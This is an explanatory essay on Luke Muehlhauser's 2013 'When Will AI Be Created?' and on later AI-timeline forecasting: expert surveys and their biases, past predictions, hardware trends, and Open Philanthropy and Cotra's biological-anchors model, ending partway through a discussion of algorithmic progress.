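# Luke Muehlhauser's "When Will AI Be Created?" and the Case for Wide Uncertainty about AI Timelines

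## What the essay asked and what it concluded

*When Will AI Be Created?* is an essay by Luke Muehlhauser on how long it will take to build human-level artificial intelligence and how much anyone can know about this. He published it on 15 May 2013 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he then headed. He concluded that the evidence did not justify confidence in either an early or a late date.

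Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. The "singularity" is a hypothetical point at which machines become smarter than people and keep improving themselves, after which the future becomes very hard to predict. In a Reddit Q&A, Muehlhauser said the institute aimed to make sure that smarter-than-human AI turns out safe and good for society, and called it basically a maths research institute plus an advocacy group. Its research was urgent if such machines were a few decades off, but its donors had better uses for their money if the machines were a few thousand years off. Muehlhauser therefore had some motive to favour early dates, but he declined to do so.

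Muehlhauser wrote the essay after a burst of press attention to AI. Kevin Drum, writing in *Mother Jones*, expected AIs to be as smart as people by 2040. Karl Smith at *Forbes* and "M.S." at *The Economist* roughly agreed with him. Moshe Vardi, who edited what Muehlhauser called the world's most-read computer science magazine, gave 2045. Muehlhauser thought the question was much harder than the similarity of these dates might suggest to a casual reader.

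### What it means to put a date on AI

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. The level needs stating because, as Forethought's *Broad Timelines* warns, people use "human-level AI", "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in different ways. *Broad Timelines* uses the term "AI timeline" for the time left before AI has truly transformative effects on the world.

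Muehlhauser was forecasting human-level AI, a system that roughly matches people across the range of intellectual work. A program that could only play chess would not qualify, even if it beat every grandmaster. The definition covers what a machine can do, regardless of how it does it. In a 2015 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser gave two reasons for preferring to forecast capabilities. AI's risks and benefits depend mostly on them, and they are probably easier to foresee over long periods than the technical solutions behind them, because economic and other incentives favour a capability more strongly than any particular way of achieving it.

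Drum's 2040 is a point forecast, a single year with no indication of how much he would have bet on it. A forecaster who wants to express doubt can spread probability over many possible years instead, and the result is a probability distribution. There is a good example in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), a study guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that also set Muehlhauser's essay as reading. Grace, who researches AI forecasting, reported a recent set of surveys in which AI researchers named the years by which they gave human-level AI a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. The middle answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. (These are the medians of three separate questions, so no single researcher need have held exactly this view.)

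The 50% year, 2040, is the median date, so AI is as likely to arrive before it as after it. The years 2022 to 2075 form an 80% interval, with a 10% chance that AI comes sooner and a 10% chance that it comes later or never. Drum and the surveyed researchers both gave 2040, but they may not have agreed, because the researchers also gave a 50% chance of a longer wait.

Two forecasts can also have the same median but intervals of very different widths. Grace listed a 2011 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a 2014 poll of Greek AI researchers, both with a median of 2050. The 80% interval spanned 122 years in the Oxford survey (2028 to 2150) and 73 years in the Greek poll (2020 to 2093). Muehlhauser's essay is mainly about how wide an honest forecaster's interval should be.

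### Decades or millennia

Muehlhauser cited a 2009 conversation between Yudkowsky and the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson on bloggingheads.tv, a video debate website, to show how far apart informed people could be. Yudkowsky expected AI within one to ten decades. Aaronson thought a few thousand years was more reasonable, though he later reconsidered that estimate. MIRI published the text of the exchange as *New Transcript* (2013) two weeks after the essay came out.

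Aaronson and Yudkowsky both assume the machine will come eventually, but they disagree about when. If "a few thousand" means three thousand, Aaronson's figure is 30 times the top of Yudkowsky's range and 300 times the bottom. Disagreements about the pace of a technology are usually much smaller, as when engineers argue over whether a new type of reactor needs ten years or thirty.

The audience was similarly divided. In the comments on *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the post where Aaronson shared the video, one reader found a wait of more than a thousand years absurd and asked what human intelligence could do that computers were unlikely to manage in the next twenty years. Aaronson replied, "Write your comment." Another reader thought even thousands of years was too low, arguing that an AI cannot deduce everything from inside a room and must test its knowledge through slow experiments.

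The size of the gap matters because the two dates have different implications for what people should do now. If there is a fair chance of human-level AI within a few decades, some people should start safety research now, because that research may also take decades, and governments have reason to pay attention. If AI is three thousand years away, almost anything written today about controlling it will be useless by the time it matters, and the same people would do more good by reducing the risks from disease or nuclear weapons.

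Aaronson accepted this reasoning, whatever he thought of the date. One commenter had called Yudkowsky's preoccupation pointless, since the singularity would either arrive or not and nobody could plan for it. Aaronson answered that obsession would be sensible for anyone who believed both that the singularity was near and that present actions had "even a fighting chance" of affecting its nature in predictable ways. Muehlhauser's essay addresses only the first belief. The commenter was disputing the second, which a forecast cannot settle. If nothing done today could influence the outcome, an early date would be no reason to act.

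Some work is also worth doing without a confident forecast that AI will arrive soon. People insure their houses against fires they think very unlikely. A government that put the chance of human-level AI within thirty years at 20% would have good reason to fund some research on it, even though it thought a longer wait more likely. Such decisions depend on the whole probability distribution, including the parts far from the median.

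### The two bounds

According to Grace's 2014 summary, Muehlhauser concluded that the evidence calls for uncertainty, and that nobody should be confident either that human-level AI is less than 30 years away or that it is more than 100 years away.

Grace attached no number to "confident". A threshold of 70% is a reasonable reading, well above an even bet and well below certainty, and it makes the claim precise enough to test. Let T be the number of years from 2013 until human-level AI arrives, and count "never" as an infinite T. The conclusion then becomes two inequalities:

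P(T < 30) < 0.7 and P(T > 100) < 0.7

Thirty years from 2013 is 2043, and a hundred years is 2113. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the first inequality means that a forecaster must assign more than 30% to AI arriving in 2043 or later, or never. The second means that they must assign more than 30% to AI arriving by 2113. A different threshold would change these percentages but not the structure of the argument.

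Those are loose requirements, as a few cases show.

| Forecast made in 2013 | Before 2043 | 2043 to 2113 | After 2113, or never | Meets both bounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans early | 69% | 31% | 0% | Yes |
| Leans late | 0% | 31% | 69% | Yes |
| Certain of 2073 | 0% | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Confident of an early date | 80% | 20% | 0% | No |
| Confident of a very late date | 0% | 10% | 90% | No |

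The forecasters in the first two rows disagree about nearly everything that would matter to a policymaker, yet both satisfy the essay's bounds. The bounds don't limit the median, so the first forecaster's could be 2020 and the second's could be 3000. Muehlhauser's essay therefore gives no single date, and comparing it with later forecasts requires comparing the probabilities of AI arriving before or after 2043 and 2113.

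Applying the same test to the essay's forecasts shows that it doesn't reliably separate modest forecasts from reckless ones. Anyone at least 70% sure of Drum's date, 2040, breaks the first bound, because that was only 27 years away. Aaronson's few thousand years breaks the second if he was that confident in it. Yudkowsky's one to ten decades, counted from 2009, covers 2019 to 2109, and it passes if he gave more than a 30% chance to 2043 or later. But someone completely certain of Vardi's date, 2045, would satisfy both bounds because it was 32 years away, even though someone only 70% sure of a date five years earlier would not.

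The third row of the table, which puts 100% on 2073, shows the same problem more clearly. That forecast is as narrow as a forecast can be, yet it satisfies both bounds. The bounds therefore do not amount to a case for wide uncertainty, because they rule out confidence at the two ends but allow any amount of it in the middle. A rule that required wide uncertainty would have to apply everywhere, for example by forbidding anyone to put 70% on any 30-year stretch.

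The case for wide uncertainty has to rest on the weakness of the evidence. Muehlhauser argued that expert surveys and extrapolated trends were too weak to fix a date, and he named events that could plausibly speed progress up or slow it down, including the end of Moore's law (the long, steady growth in the number of components on a chip) and the collapse of society. If that argument is sound, it counts against confidence in 2073 as much as in 2040, because evidence too poor to tell 2043 from 2113 is also too poor to pick out a year between them. If it is unsound, and someone has good evidence for 2073, they can be confident in that date without violating either of the two inequalities.

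The second bound is more useful than the first for deciding whether to start work now. Anyone who accepts it gives human-level AI a more than 30% chance of arriving within a century, which is enough to rule out the relaxed attitude that a wait of a few thousand years would justify. It is not enough to establish urgency, because the late-leaning forecaster in the table gives AI no chance of arriving before 2043 and could reasonably wait a while. A view about the next thirty years also requires some idea of how the probability is distributed within the bounds.

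Later in 2013, Benja Fallenstein, a research associate at MIRI, and Alex Mennen, of the University of California, Berkeley, forecast an event that comes before AGI itself: the point when people have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) quoted their metaphor, in which the plane has not taken off yet and the question is when it will start taxiing to the runway. They modelled the wait with a Pareto distribution, which has a very long tail. On this curve, the chance of the event in any one year is highest at the start and shrinks the longer nothing happens. Compared with a bell curve with the same median, it puts more probability close to the present. They therefore recommended much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a bell curve would suggest.

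An AI-generated abstract of Fallenstein and Mennen's *Predicting AGI* (2013) gives a 13% chance that taxiing begins within 30 years and a 20% chance that it begins between 40 and 90 years out. At least one of these figures is probably wrong. If the chance for the first 30 years is only 13%, and the yearly chance never rises after that, the chance for years 40 to 90 is at most about 17%. If the 13% is correct, the model is well within Muehlhauser's first bound, because AGI cannot arrive before taxiing begins. The model is close to the second bound or past it, because the same arithmetic gives at least a 63% chance that taxiing has not begun by 2113.

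## How the essay weighed surveys, past predictions and trends

Muehlhauser's case for uncertainty depends on how good the evidence was in 2013. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, from the forecasting group where Grace worked, summarizes his argument that surveys are unreliable, hardware trends are not enough without software, and software may advance in jumps. He was right that none of this evidence could identify the year AI would be created. But he went too far in criticizing surveys, and there was a better objection to them than the one he chose.

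### Surveys of experts

Muehlhauser suspected that the existing surveys were of little use because of sampling bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey differ systematically from the people whose opinion one wants. Someone who expects human-level AI in three hundred years is unlikely to make a career of it, attend a conference about it or fill in a questionnaire on when it will arrive. A poll at such a conference will therefore produce early dates even if everyone answers honestly.

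Grace disagreed in the comments under *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*. She thought the bias was probably a few decades at most, and that its direction was known. If a survey includes too many optimists, AGI should arrive later than the survey predicts, so the survey still sets a bound. For instance, if experts give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, the real chance is probably no higher.

She estimated the size of the selection bias by comparing groups. The belief that AGI is near should draw people into AGI research more strongly than into AI research generally, most of which concerns narrow tasks. Among the public predictions made since 2000 in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, a gap of 18 years. The median for people from outside AI and futurism was 2101, but there were only six of them. According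 to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, the bias is probably no larger than such gaps, since AGI researchers may also give earlier dates because they know more.

The direction of experts' errors is less certain than Grace suggested. One commenter pointed out that physicists such as Kelvin had declared human flight impossible, so experts can also predict dates that are too late. Grace's post itself mentions a remark by Nils Nilsson, an early AI scientist, that his colleagues were wary after past failures and tried hard to stay respectable, which could also make their predicted dates later.

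The gaps between groups are sometimes larger. At AI@50, a 2006 conference on the fiftieth anniversary of the field's founding workshop, 123 participants voted on the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference gave a median of 2040 for a machine that passes the Turing test by passing for a human in conversation. The higher bar in the AI@50 question must explain some of the difference, but who attended each conference probably explains a good deal of it.

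Müller and Bostrom ran the best survey of the period. They polled four groups, one of which (TOP100) was the 100 most-cited living AI scientists. In 2015 Muehlhauser called the TOP100 poll the only survey whose participants were mostly AI scientists, were not mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI, and were chosen by an objective criterion. He could not have used it in the essay, because Müller and Bostrom drew up the TOP100 list in the same month that he published.

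They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The 29 respondents gave these years.

| Chance of HLMI | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

The means are later because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 but none before 2012, so a few very late answers raise the average a lot. Across all four groups, 28 of the 170 respondents said that HLMI would never reach a 90% chance, and Müller and Bostrom excluded these most sceptical answers from the calculations.

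The results give Grace some support. The most-cited scientists gave AI a 50% chance of being created by 2050, only ten years later than the participants in two AGI conferences did, and their date for a 90% chance was only five years later. But 71 of the 100 scientists did not reply, and many of them may have thought the question silly.

If the bias really is three decades, moving the TOP100 medians that much later gives a 50% chance of AI by 2080 and a 90% chance by 2100. A forecaster with those views would easily satisfy both of the essay's bounds, since they would not be confident that AI will arrive before 2043 or that it will take until after 2113. The surveys therefore gave some support to Muehlhauser's own conclusion. By 2015 he had moved towards this view, noting that experts could have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away but had not.

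A better reason for distrust is that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. The economist Robin Hanson asked researchers how far their part of AI had come in the past 20 years, as a fraction of the distance still to go. Many answered around 5%, and most saw no particular acceleration. Grace calculated that such answers imply a wait of about 200 years, whereas researchers who are asked for a date typically say a few decades. Hanson's sample was informal, so part of the discrepancy may come from whom he asked. But if researchers hold both views at once, at least one view is badly wrong, and better sampling would not reveal which. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn’t a great guide*, report that Grace thought people should treat such dates as only weak evidence.

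### Why experts might forecast badly

Muehlhauser's second argument against relying on experts would apply even if a survey sampled them perfectly. Research on expert judgement had found that people forecast some kinds of things well and others badly, and human-level AI looked like something they would forecast badly.

According to Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), experts do well on repetitive tasks that they can break into parts and analyse objectively, and especially on tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. They do badly on unique problems with no feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained and can adjust, but an AI researcher who predicts human-level AI in 2050 may never learn whether the prediction was right. Of the features that help experts perform well, Armstrong and Sotala found only one that clearly applied to AI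 forecasters, which was that everybody expects them to make mistakes.

They also distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress through steady work and money, and project managers can often estimate how long it will take. Insight is an idea that nobody has had yet. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. They thought its age suggested that a proof was not imminent, but noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict such things. If human-level AI needs insights, forecasters are worse off than the mathematicians, who at least know what statement they have to prove.

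AI researchers may not be the right experts to ask. A commenter in Grace's reading group compared them to bakers, whose skill with cakes tells them little about the future of the cake industry. Another reader replied that no better experts existed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives a reason to agree with the first commenter. It examines the dispute over whether AGI will transform society and concludes that the two sides differ mainly in their philosophy of technological change and its history, and much less over the technology itself. If the same is true of disputes about when AI will arrive, a researcher's technical knowledge settles only a small part of the question.

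### The 95 predictions, and an error

Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Sotala, of MIRI, then checked whether the record was as poor as this theory implies. On MIRI's behalf, two researchers had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint where the predictor gave a range.

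The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Many predictions still clustered between 16 and 25 years ahead, including 21 of 62 by experts (34%) and 13 of 33 by non-experts (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past failures. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

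The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. It had a column for the method behind each prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". This seems to have meant that an expert was relying on intuition, or that a non-expert was relying on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had that label, the same as the supposed number of experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date therefore counted as a non-expert, and Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and at least three others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, blamed a misunderstanding about how the data had been coded, and pointed out that Grace could catch the error only because the data were public.

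Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by who had made them.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions clearly differ, though some rows are based on very small samples. There is therefore no longer evidence that AI researchers predict no differently from anyone else. This doesn't show that they predict better, because the differences could come from the optimism that drew them to the field.

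The correction does not change the wide disagreement, which never depended on the labels. Armstrong also still saw the cluster in every group except "others". The cluster is not proof of bias, because twenty years might have been a sensible estimate. It becomes suspicious if people keep saying "twenty years" as the decades pass. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 placed AI a similar number of years ahead, but this is a weak test because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. In 2015 Muehlhauser offered an innocent explanation for the cluster. People with no idea when something will happen may settle on 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner needs a clear path and anything later sounds overconfident.

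The resemblance to failed predictions was weaker evidence than Armstrong and Sotala made it seem. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. A 1970 prediction that AI would take a hundred years could not be among the failures, even if it later proves wrong. So the failures were bound to be mostly short-range forecasts, whether or not forecasters had any skill.

Muehlhauser's argument still holds up fairly well. As Grace summarised it, he appealed to research on what makes people good at forecasting, and the spreadsheet error does not affect that research.

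### What early researchers really predicted

In a 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser tracked down many of the original sources and found that the early hype about AI was real but later writers had exaggerated it. His finding bears on the common argument that today's predicted dates should be pushed later because AI researchers have always promised too much.

Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, famously predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines could do "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in work in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in services that depended on face-to-face contact. So it isn't clear that he was describing human-level AI in the essay's sense.

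The best-known quotation from Marvin Minsky, another founder, is even weaker evidence. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Another researcher Darrach had interviewed said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot the article was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

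Other predictions from the period really were optimistic. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science by about 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to around 1994. In AI Impacts' cleaned-up version of the data, all six predictions from before 1980 gave shorter waits than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of doing so, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time.

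But people who published predictions were not typical of the field. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, which was too optimistic. Another 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and the largest group, 42%, expected them later than that. (Müller and Bostrom give lower percentages that add up to only 62. Theirs look like head counts, since 19 and 25 people out of 60 would give Muehlhauser's 32% and 42%.)

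After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the collection contains only three individual predictions of it made between 1971 and 1992. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow area, such as configuring computer orders. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers warned colleagues against raising expectations too high.

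Some outsiders assessed early AI work more accurately than its practitioners did. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the AI methods of the day in a 1965 report, and Muehlhauser found the criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. But he was not sure he would have believed them at the time, when most experts did not. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) included Dreyfus's criticism among five case studies of famous predictions, and concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

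So the record gives little reason to shift every date later by a fixed amount. It is also too narrow to support firm conclusions about AI forecasters in general. AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, which left 65 individual forecasts. Of these, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. MIRI's contractors had assembled the original collection, and Yudkowsky belonged to the circle of futurists. Contractors with different contacts might have found quite different predictions.

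### Extending the hardware trend

In the same 2015 review of methods, Muehlhauser cited a large study of past technology forecasts that suggested extending measured trends usually works better than asking experts. The price of a given amount of computation had fallen steadily for decades, which made it an excellent trend to extend. Drum used this kind of reasoning to arrive at his date of 2040.

The argument has three steps. The forecaster estimates how much calculation the human brain does, extends the falling price of computing into the future, and reads off the year when a brain's worth becomes affordable. If it now costs K times the available budget, and the price halves every d years, the wait is

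d × log₂ K

With a price that halves every two years and a brain that costs a thousand times too much, the wait is about 20 years.

K is uncertain because estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, and each factor of a thousand moves the date by 20 years in this example. The published dates therefore vary widely. By one method, associated with Moravec, a brain's worth of computing was already available in 2015 for about $3 an hour. Under another set of assumptions, an AI would compete with a person paid $100 an hour at some point between 2027 and 2055, and a third set gave 2042 to 2087.

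That is still a range of decades, and no plausible error in K would produce Aaronson's few thousand years. The hardware argument's more serious weakness is that it leaves out software. If the $3 estimate was right, sufficient hardware existed by 2015 but human-level AI did not, so something else was missing. Most AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to expected software to be the main bottleneck. As an example, he said that computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain for some time, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that looked after itself outdoors as a bee does. Forecasters sometimes added a few years for the "difficulty of software", but as far as he could tell they were guessing. Armstrong and Sotala similarly objected that the hardware argument treats AI as pure grind, and that its proponents often fail to show that no new insight is needed.

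Muehlhauser thought it would be no easier to extend a software trend instead, because software often improves in jumps and its progress is hard to measure well. He also gave little weight to the fact that hardware extrapolations and expert surveys produced similar dates, because the experts may simply have absorbed Moravec's and Kurzweil's well-known extrapolations.

Muehlhauser was right to reject the dates. His separation of hardware from software was harder to defend, and by 2015 he was saying so himself, because recent advances in deep learning had come from algorithms and graphics chips together. Aaronson later recalled in *On being wrong about AI* that enlarging neural networks had produced abilities in a way neither he nor Yudkowsky expected. More computing power was helping to solve the software problem. The simple brain comparison left out this possibility, but Open Philanthropy's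 compute-based models took it into account from 2020.

### Events that could change the pace

Even a sound trend can break, and over several decades there is time for a great deal to happen. Muehlhauser's essay named eight possible disruptions. Four would probably slow AI down:

- an end to Moore's law
- the exhaustion of the easier discoveries
- the collapse of society
- a reluctance to go on developing AI, for example because of widespread fears about safety

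The other four would probably speed it up:

- a discovery in neuroscience that revealed how the brain produces general intelligence
- the enhancement of human abilities, which would help research in many fields
- quantum computing
- a tipping point in the incentives to develop AI

The last of these works through investment. As the AI scientist Stuart Russell described it, once an application is good enough to sell, even small improvements are worth large sums, which attracts more investment and leads to further improvements.

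The list includes factors that could speed up AI and factors that could slow it down, so it widens a forecast without clearly shifting its midpoint. Müller and Bostrom told survey respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so their answers leave out the risk of societal collapse. Someone who gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2070 on that assumption, and who also saw a 10% chance that a collapse would prevent it, should have put the overall chance at about 81%.

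## How Muehlhauser's view compares with Open Philanthropy's later forecasts

The 2013 essay limits how confident a forecaster may be, but it gives no forecast. Muehlhauser gave his own two years later, in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), the study he wrote for Open Philanthropy. Its target was HLMI, which he defined more tightly than Müller and Bostrom had. It is a machine that can

- do 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists
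- do each at least as well as the median worker in that job
- learn each with six months of training or less
- work at no more than 10,000 times that worker's cost

The cost condition is so generous that a machine that replaced a $30-an-hour bookkeeper for $300,000 an hour would still qualify, so HLMI could exist for some time before any employer wanted it. Muehlhauser suggested changing the conditions for other purposes. For example, someone worried about losing control of AI might ask when a machine could match the 90th-percentile worker in a few fields, such as AI research and computer security, at any cost. Few forecasters defined what they were predicting this precisely, and he was unsure how to combine predictions that might be about radically different things.

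### A range of 10 to 120 years

Muehlhauser's 70% interval for the wait was "something like 10–120 years". In the report as first published, he warned that this figure was unstable, since he would be as likely to say 15–90 years as 10–150 if he forgot his answer and somebody asked again (Muehlhauser, 2015).

An interval leaves open how the probability is spread, so testing it against the essay's two bounds takes an assumption. Suppose that the 30% outside the interval falls equally on both sides, and that the wait follows a lognormal curve, on which a wait of less than half the median is as likely as one of more than double. The median is then

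√(10 × 120) ≈ 35 years

which is about 2050. The table applies the same kind of curve to his alternative answers too. These are illustrations, and Muehlhauser published no such curves.

| 70% interval | Median | Within 30 years | Beyond 100 years | By the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–120 years, equal tails | 2050 | 45% | 19% | 17% |
| 15–90 years, equal tails | 2052 | 41% | 12% | 9% |
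| 10–150 years, equal tails | 2054 | 42% | 23% | 17% |
| 10–120 years, 5% earlier and 25% later | 2074 | 27% | 31% | 6% |

All four curves easily meet both of the 2013 bounds. The bottom row is included because Muehlhauser also predicted "confidently" that HLMI would not arrive within 10 years, while equal tails imply a 15% chance that it would. He may have meant only 85% confidence. If he meant 95%, more of the probability must lie beyond 120 years, and the median moves 24 years later. We therefore can't infer his median date from the interval, and he may not have had a settled one.

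The ten-year prediction was right. When the ten years ended in October 2025, no machine could do 95% of human occupations, many of which are manual.

### Four ways to forecast better

Muehlhauser found it hard to learn why forecasters disagreed, because hardly any showed enough reasoning for a critic to identify a wrong number. In conversation he sometimes changed people's minds about one piece of the argument, such as the significance of past failed predictions, but they rarely changed their dates. He suspected that those pieces had never determined their forecasts, and that the same might be true of his own.

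The essay proposed that forecasters could improve their predictions by stating explicit probabilities, combining many people's judgments, naming signposts that would show which way events were heading, and breaking the question into parts. In a follow-up on MIRI's blog (2013) nine days later, Muehlhauser cited ACE, a US intelligence agency's forecasting programme, as an example of using explicit probabilities and combined judgments.

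Open Philanthropy tried all four in some form. Its staff wrote probabilities into internal grant write-ups, and many of them trained in calibration, the skill of being right 70% of the time when one says 70%. But Muehlhauser (2019) admitted in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most of these forecasts were quick and loosely worded.

In that study he tried to learn whether forecasts made ten or more years ahead are any good, and he found little he could learn from the historical record. Some forecasts were too vague to score. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is not, because the forecasters didn't say what would count. Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, and their forecasts could rarely be compared with a simple baseline. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's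 studies of expert judgment avoid most of these problems, but when he published in 2005, only a few of his ten-year forecasts and none of his 25-year ones had come due.

The finding undercuts some of Muehlhauser's own earlier reasoning. In 2015 he preferred trends over experts on the basis of a review that, by 2019, he counted among the studies with too many limitations to learn much from. The lack of good evidence about long-range forecasts gives no reason to trust a thirty-year forecast, but it doesn't show that such forecasts are worthless either.

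One source of evidence on aggregation and signposts is a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Its 111 questions covered topics such as benchmark scores, computing power and numbers of papers, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that the combined forecasts narrowly beat chance. A forecaster who spread probability evenly over the possible answers would score roughly zero. The combined forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across the site.

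Overall, the forecasts were not biased toward faster or slower progress, but only because they underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and publications. Some of the questions were also poor indicators of AI progress. Several computing questions were about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and train little AI. Forecasts looking two years ahead were about as accurate as those looking less than a year ahead, which is mildly encouraging but is almost no evidence about the accuracy of thirty-year forecasts.

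### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, took decomposition furthest. When she released her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that its conclusions did not yet reflect the organisation's "institutional view". She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, defining it as software with an impact at least as profound as the industrial revolution's, enough to raise world economic growth to 20% or 30% a year.

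Her model starts with the compute needed to train such a system using 2020 methods. Nobody knew the figure, so she based six guesses on biology, the "anchors" in the report's title. Three assume a network on the scale of the human brain and differ in the length of the tasks it must learn from.

| Anchor | Training takes about as much calculation as | Median need in 2020 (operations) | Need halves every |
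|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | a brain-scale network learning from tasks of seconds | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| Genome | a network with about as much information as the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | a brain-scale network learning from tasks of hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
| Long horizon | a brain-scale network learning from tasks of up to years | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
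| Evolution | all animal brains did over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, so even the short-horizon anchor is a hundred million times as large. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra assigned 90% of her probability to the anchors and 10% to the possibility that all of them were far too low.

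Task length matters because a million attempts at an hour-long task take far more compute than a million attempts at a one-second task. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, reported in *Forecasting transformative AI* that reviewers disputed this part most. He gave the example that a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay one sentence at a time, without training on whole essays. If scientific work can also be broken into short steps, the anchors that require less compute are the right ones.

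The model then projects three trends. Computing gets cheaper. Developers spend more, with a billion dollars on a single training run by 2025 and eventually a trillion or beyond. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, at the rates in the table and up to a limit for each anchor. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when

spending ÷ price per operation ≥ operations needed

Repeating this for each anchor and weighting the answers gives a probability for every year. The median was about 2052. Karnofsky summarised the distribution as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

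Cotra's model is a stronger form of the old hardware argument. Muehlhauser had grown more sceptical of that argument after 2015, and in an April 2016 revision of his report he was "inclined to place very little weight" on it. Cotra addressed several of his objections. She estimated the compute needed to train a system, whereas older versions of the argument considered only the compute needed to run one. She also used a wide range for the brain's requirements and included budgets and software. But Muehlhauser had also seen no clear way to extrapolate progress in algorithms, and Cotra had little evidence on this. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise for it directly, as they could for a benchmark. She said she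 had spent less time on this component than on any other.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to be the model's most consequential error. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander drew on John Crox's comparison of the model's assumptions with later data. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to improve by around 30% a year, and they improved about threefold. With some smaller errors in the same direction, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

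A rough calculation shows how much that matters. If the need is K times what developers can already afford, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait is log K ÷ log g. For a gap of a trillion, that is 22 years at 3.6 and 12 years at 10.7. (The real model has spending growth slow down eventually, which makes the waits longer.)

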